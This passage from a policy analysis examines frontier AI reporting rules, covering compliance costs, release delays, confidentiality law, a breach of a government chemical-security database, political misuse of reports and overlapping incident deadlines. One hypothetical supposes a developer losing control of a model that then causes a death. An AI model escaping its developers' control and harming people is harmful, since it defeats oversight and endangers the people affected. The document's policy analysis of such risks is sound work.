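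Other commenters wanted BIS to collect more. Chaudhry's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, asked for wider quarterly reports that would give a truer picture of red-team results, a register of large collections of chips, and a confidential channel for employees. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed a voluntary channel through which staff and outsiders could report without adding to companies' paperwork. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but urged Congress to authorise it explicitly, which would have made the reports harder for the next president to cancel. President Trump cancelled them three months later.

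### What a thirty-day hold costs

Suppose a new model would earn its developer $2 billion a year. If officials hold it back for 30 days, they defer

$2 billion × 30/365 ≈ $164 million

in revenue. A single day defers about $5.5 million, more than seven times what the whole industry would spend on BIS's reports in a year.

How much of the $164 million the developer loses depends on what happens afterwards. If every sale takes place a month later, the company loses only the use of the money for a month, which at 10% a year is worth about $16 million on a year's revenue. But if a better model will replace this one on a fixed date, the company never recovers the month of sales. The loss could exceed $164 million if customers sign long contracts with a rival in the meantime. In each case, the lost profit is smaller than the lost revenue, because the company saves the cost of running the model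 for customers it doesn't have.

The two restrictions of summer 2026 were shorter. Anthropic's models were off the market for up to 18 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited launch of GPT-5.6 and news that the government had approved a broad one. Delays of those lengths would defer about $99 million and $66 million for the invented model. Delays also hurt customers, such as a hospital that would have used the model to find flaws in its own software. But the usual reason for a delay is to hold back criminals who would use the model to attack that hospital.

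A reporting duty doesn't by itself delay or block a model's release. BIS's rule would have given officials no power over release, and even the voluntary 30-day review need not delay a launch if the developer submits the model while its own staff are still testing it. So a company that opposes reporting because of the cost of delay is objecting to a power that officials might acquire later, or might use informally once they know what the model can do.

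For the largest developers, most of the dispute seems to be about that power. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* urges Congress to adopt nationally the requirements that California, New York and Illinois share, including incident reports. But OpenAI complained publicly when the government asked it to limit a launch for less than two weeks. The company has other reasons to prefer one federal law, but it evidently doesn't regard reporting as the main threat to its business.

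### Smaller firms

BIS certified that its rule would not significantly affect many small businesses, which it defined as those with no more than $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees. It reasoned that only well-resourced companies could afford the amount of computation the rule covers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) similarly argues that the thresholds in President Biden's order covered so few developers and cloud companies that regulatory burden was much less of a concern.

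There could be exceptions, but they are unlikely to be struggling firms. A start-up that has spent $400 million of its investors' money on training and has only $20 million in revenue might count as small under BIS's definition. Spending $50,000 on reporting would add about 0.01% to its training costs. A delay would hurt the firm much more, because it may have no other product to sell while it waits.

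The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also rely on high thresholds to protect small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the bill would let smaller innovators build technology instead of navigating federal red tape, Ripon Advance reported. But some obligations can reach companies below any threshold. Tam advises businesses that use frontier models to review their contracts with developers for new safety and reporting obligations. If a ten-person company builds a product on another company's model, its contract might require it to keep logs and report failures. Agencies would not count the hours this takes, because they did not ask for the logs.

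### When it pays not to look

A company that must report a danger has a reason not to discover it. Suppose a developer is considering an unusual test that costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a serious problem. If it finds one, it has to tell officials, who will hold the $2 billion model for 30 days. Treating the deferred revenue as lost, the company can expect the test to cost

$1 million + 0.1 × $164 million ≈ $17.4 million.

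If the company cared only about money, it would run the test only if knowing about the problem were worth more than that cost, perhaps because it could then avoid a lawsuit or a ruined reputation. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not change this calculation much.

Companies will probably still run standard tests to avoid looking irresponsible, because an official who reads five companies' reports will notice if one has no results on biological weapons. That pressure is weaker for a danger nobody else has thought of, since nobody would notice the missing test. Officials could require a fixed set of tests for familiar dangers, but for unfamiliar ones they would have to reduce what it costs a company to find them. If a company that reports promptly faced a hold of three days instead of 30, the expected cost of the unusual test would fall from $17.4 million to about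 $2.6 million.

### How the law protects a report

BIS said it would treat everything submitted under its rule as confidential, so companies would not have had to request confidentiality. Under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, an official who wilfully discloses such information faces the same penalties as someone who refuses to answer. Federal employees who reveal trade secrets without authority also face dismissal under the Trade Secrets Act.

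Journalists and competitors can request government files under the Freedom of Information Act, but several exemptions would cover most of what a developer reports. Agencies can withhold classified information, information that another statute protects, and confidential commercial information. In a 2019 case about supermarkets' sales data, the Supreme Court interpreted the last exemption broadly, holding that it applies at least when a company keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same. State laws such as SB 53 have their own exemptions, and New York lets companies protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security by redacting the safety frameworks they must publish, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

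The rules on sharing are looser inside government. Section 705(d) forbids publication and disclosure but doesn't list which agencies may see a report. BIS carries out its industry surveys at the request of others, including the armed forces, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA, so some sharing is part of their purpose. If one agency passes information to another, the Paperwork Reduction Act subjects the recipient's staff to the same penalties for unlawful disclosure. This keeps the information within government, but it doesn't stop the second agency from using the report for its own purposes, such as an investigation.

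Census law is much stricter. It lets officials use a person's or company's answers only to produce statistics, so the answers can't become evidence against whoever gave them. A rule like that would make developers more candid, but it would also stop officials from using a report to warn a hospital or question a company about a dangerous model. Frontier reporting needs a rule in between, with a list of permitted uses that includes urgent warnings and excludes, say, an unrelated consumer-protection case.

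SB 53 lets California's officials decide whether to pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. Before sharing a report, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

Even aggregate figures can reveal a company's confidential data. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the government keep companies' filings confidential and publish an annual aggregate report. If only two companies exceed the reporting threshold, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. Statistical agencies usually withhold such totals, and with so few frontier developers, the government might have to withhold many of them.

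### The break-in at the chemical-security system

Legal penalties deter officials from leaking a report but do little to stop a foreign hacker. Chemical plants used the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system run by the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, to tell the government about their most dangerous materials and how they guarded them. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder broke into a remote-access device connected to the system, installed a hidden control program and used it several times over two days. A few days earlier, CISA had ordered other agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same make of device.

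CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied anything, but it could not rule out access to surveys of the plants' chemicals, assessments of their weaknesses, their security plans, and personal details of people the plants had submitted for checks against terrorist watchlists. The files were encrypted, and CISA said the intruder's type of access did not extend to the keys. It notified the plants in June, about five months after the intrusion.

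The legal authority for the chemical-security programme had expired on 28 July 2023, almost six months before the break-in. Companies no longer had to submit information, and the government could no longer enforce the security plans it had on file. But it still held the files companies had supplied, which left those companies at risk.

A store of frontier AI reports would attract at least as much interest. BIS described the information it wanted as extremely sensitive and asked commenters how to collect and store it. An intruder who got all of it could learn which companies had the best models, where they kept their computing clusters, how they protected their weights and which dangerous abilities their testers had found. Without such a store, a spy would have to break into each company separately to get the same material, and some of the companies probably have better security than the government.

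Each additional recipient raises the risk of a breach. Suppose a company sends the same report to three governments, and each has a 2% chance of a serious breach in any year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is about 6% in a year and 26% over five years.

The surest way for governments to protect the information thieves want most is not to collect it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommends that reports omit commercially sensitive details that thieves could use to build competing systems. Officials can learn how dangerous a model is from its test results without knowing how to train another. Information about security weaknesses is harder to omit, because officials need some of it to judge whether a rival state could steal the model's weights. They could inspect records of these weaknesses at the company's offices and take away only their conclusions.

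Officials should also delete reports they no longer need. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data and to delete it once it has served its purpose. Under such a rule, CISA would have had to justify keeping the chemical plants' files after July 2023. Officials still need to follow trends, but for that they only have to keep a few figures for each model, such as its training compute and its scores on standard tests.

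### Using reports to favour or punish

Critics of mandatory reporting also worry that officials with a legal right to read the files could misuse them. An official who knows a company's release date could time an investigation to spoil it, or tip off a favoured competitor. A president who disliked a company could invoke the national-defence exception in section 705(d) to publish its worst confidential test results while keeping other companies' results secret. The section doesn't provide for anyone to review a president's decision to disclose.

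Evidence from 2026 shows that officials had both wide discretion and a motive. The Center for American Progress notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February. While the administration was trying in court to label the company a "supply chain risk", which can shut a supplier out of military work, the Commerce Department separately imposed export controls on its models. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic over a similar contract. The think tank also describes a hypothetical case in which the administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" before an election and refuses it to the Democrats.

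That last case is hypothetical. None of the think tank's examples involves an official misusing a confidential report, and no such case from 2026 is public. But such misuse would be hard for outsiders to detect, so the lack of known cases is only weak reassurance.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that informal negotiations ended the restrictions on both companies. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce safety testing and transparency. Dean Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that a new body would escape politics. He warns in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light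 touch* that both the industry and its opponents would pressure a licensing agency, and that licensing would concentrate too much power over such a basic technology. His objection to licensing is weaker against an office that only collects reports, since either side would gain less from capturing it.

Supporters of collection reply that Congress can write limits into the law and check that officials observe them. The congressional override that the Center for American Progress suggests would be a weak limit, because under a 1983 Supreme Court decision Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing a measure that the president can veto. A restriction that ends after 30 days unless a court or Congress extends it would protect a company better, because the president would need somebody else's agreement to keep it in place.

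Tax law is a closer model for protecting the reports themselves. President Nixon's staff sought tax information about his opponents, and in 1976 Congress made tax returns confidential and restricted which officials could see them. A later law made it a crime for the president, the vice president or their staff to ask the tax authority to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. Congress could similarly keep developers' reports in an agency and require White House staff to request a company's file in writing and send a copy of the request to the congressional committees that oversee the agency.

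The incident-reporting channel now being set up has the opposite design, since it belongs to a White House task force whose leaders include the FTC's chairman. Congressional oversight was also weak in 2026. Several senators wrote to ask the administration about its testing framework, which remains secret. A Congress with a different majority may press harder from January, but companies deciding what to put in a report need limits that don't depend on election results.

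### One incident and four deadlines

In Washington, companies mention duplicate reporting more often than any other cost. John Bailey compares the three state laws in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* and considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. AEI generally favours free markets, so his view is some evidence that the content of these laws is less controversial than their number.

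To illustrate the overlap, suppose that Representative Moran's incident-reporting bill has become law by 1 March 2027. On that day, a developer establishes that it lost control of a model and that somebody died as a result.

| Law | What starts the clock | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | The company determines that an incident occurred | 4 March |
| Moran's bill | The company knows or reasonably believes it | 8 March |
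| EU code of practice | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | 11 March |
| California's SB 53 | The company discovers the incident | 16 March |

The company could write one report by 4 March and send it to all four. If each report took 20 hours, sending one report would save 60 hours, or $9,000. Lawyers would probably spend more time deciding whether each law applied, because the reporting deadlines could run from different days and a less serious event might count under EU law but not under California law.

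Observers disagree about how much the differences between state AI laws matter. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that America's experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state laws is costly, confusing and self-defeating, and calls for a federal law that overrides the states. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says New York avoided adding to a patchwork by aligning its law with California's. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, at George Washington University, finds that the laws of California, New York and Illinois share their scope, definitions and core duties. California contributes transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois audits, and together the laws form a coherent regime that resembles the EU's AI Act.

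For frontier developers, the evidence favours the second group. OpenAI, which has to comply with all of these laws, says that the state frameworks share common requirements and align with international approaches. At a December 2026 panel, trade association head Matt Schruers described a real conflict, in which laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. But that example, which Keith reported, comes from online safety rules, not frontier AI. Schruers also warned that states could adopt different definitions of AI products. This could still happen, since Utah's Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill and Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

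CSIS compared state and international rules and found that governments broadly agree on what frontier AI laws should do but differ on definitions and scope. It cautions that such details have often blocked legislation. An unclear definition can cause trouble even within a single regime. LawAI, a legal research institute, writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI also has not said whether it reported the breach of the Australian health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be partly responsible. Merging several forms into one would not help a company that can't tell whether it has to file any of them.

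### Cheaper ways to collect

A single form that several governments accept would remove most of the duplication. SB 53 already allows part of this, because California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting scheme if the scheme is at least equivalent to the state's own, even if it sends no reports to California. The state would then depend on the federal government to pass on what it learned. Separate reports are partly a safeguard against one government losing interest, as the federal government did in January 2025. Sending a shared form directly to each government would keep that safeguard, but it would also give thieves more places to steal the report from. Governments would also have to agree on every change to the questions, which could take longer than a generation of models lasts. Fiefia objected on similar grounds to suspending state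 laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI".

Requiring reports only when something changes would save developers a modest amount. On BIS's figures for 15 companies, a developer with nothing new in two quarters of the year would save about 167 hours, or $25,000. But officials who receive no report can't tell whether nothing has happened, the company has forgotten, or it has decided that a change was too small to mention. A quarterly affirmation like the one BIS planned, signed by a named executive, would cost almost nothing and show that the company hadn't forgotten. Officials could also define how large a change must be to require a report, so that less is left to the company's judgment.

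High computation thresholds exempt small companies from reporting and leave officials with a manageable number of reports. They also miss companies that reach the same abilities with less computation. Developers just below the threshold could answer two or three questions a year instead of the full set, which would give officials some warning that an efficient rival was catching up. If 20 such companies spent ten hours each on the answers, the total would be 200 hours, or $30,000.

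Protecting companies that promptly disclose problems costs the government no money and addresses companies' reluctance to look for them. LawAI recommends stronger incentives for voluntary reports in the EU, where the scope of the reporting duty is unclear and companies can use that as a reason not to report. But protection can weaken accountability. If it is too generous, a careless company can escape punishment by reporting quickly each time, and its victims may lose the right to sue. A narrower version would reduce the reporting company's penalty but still let victims sue, and would not apply if the company had previously ignored the same fault.

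Expiry dates force a government to decide whether it still needs the information. Every federal form already has one, since an agency has to justify its paperwork again at least every three years. But useful parts of a system can expire along with the useless ones. The 2015 law on sharing information about digital threats lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress had not renewed it. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that a House draft from June would have extended that law through fiscal 2035, but companies still can't count on it. Legislators could avoid this problem by letting the duty to report expire while the protection for past reports continues. The law should also set a date for destroying the files, so that the government doesn't keep them after the programme ends, as it did with the chemical plants' security plans.
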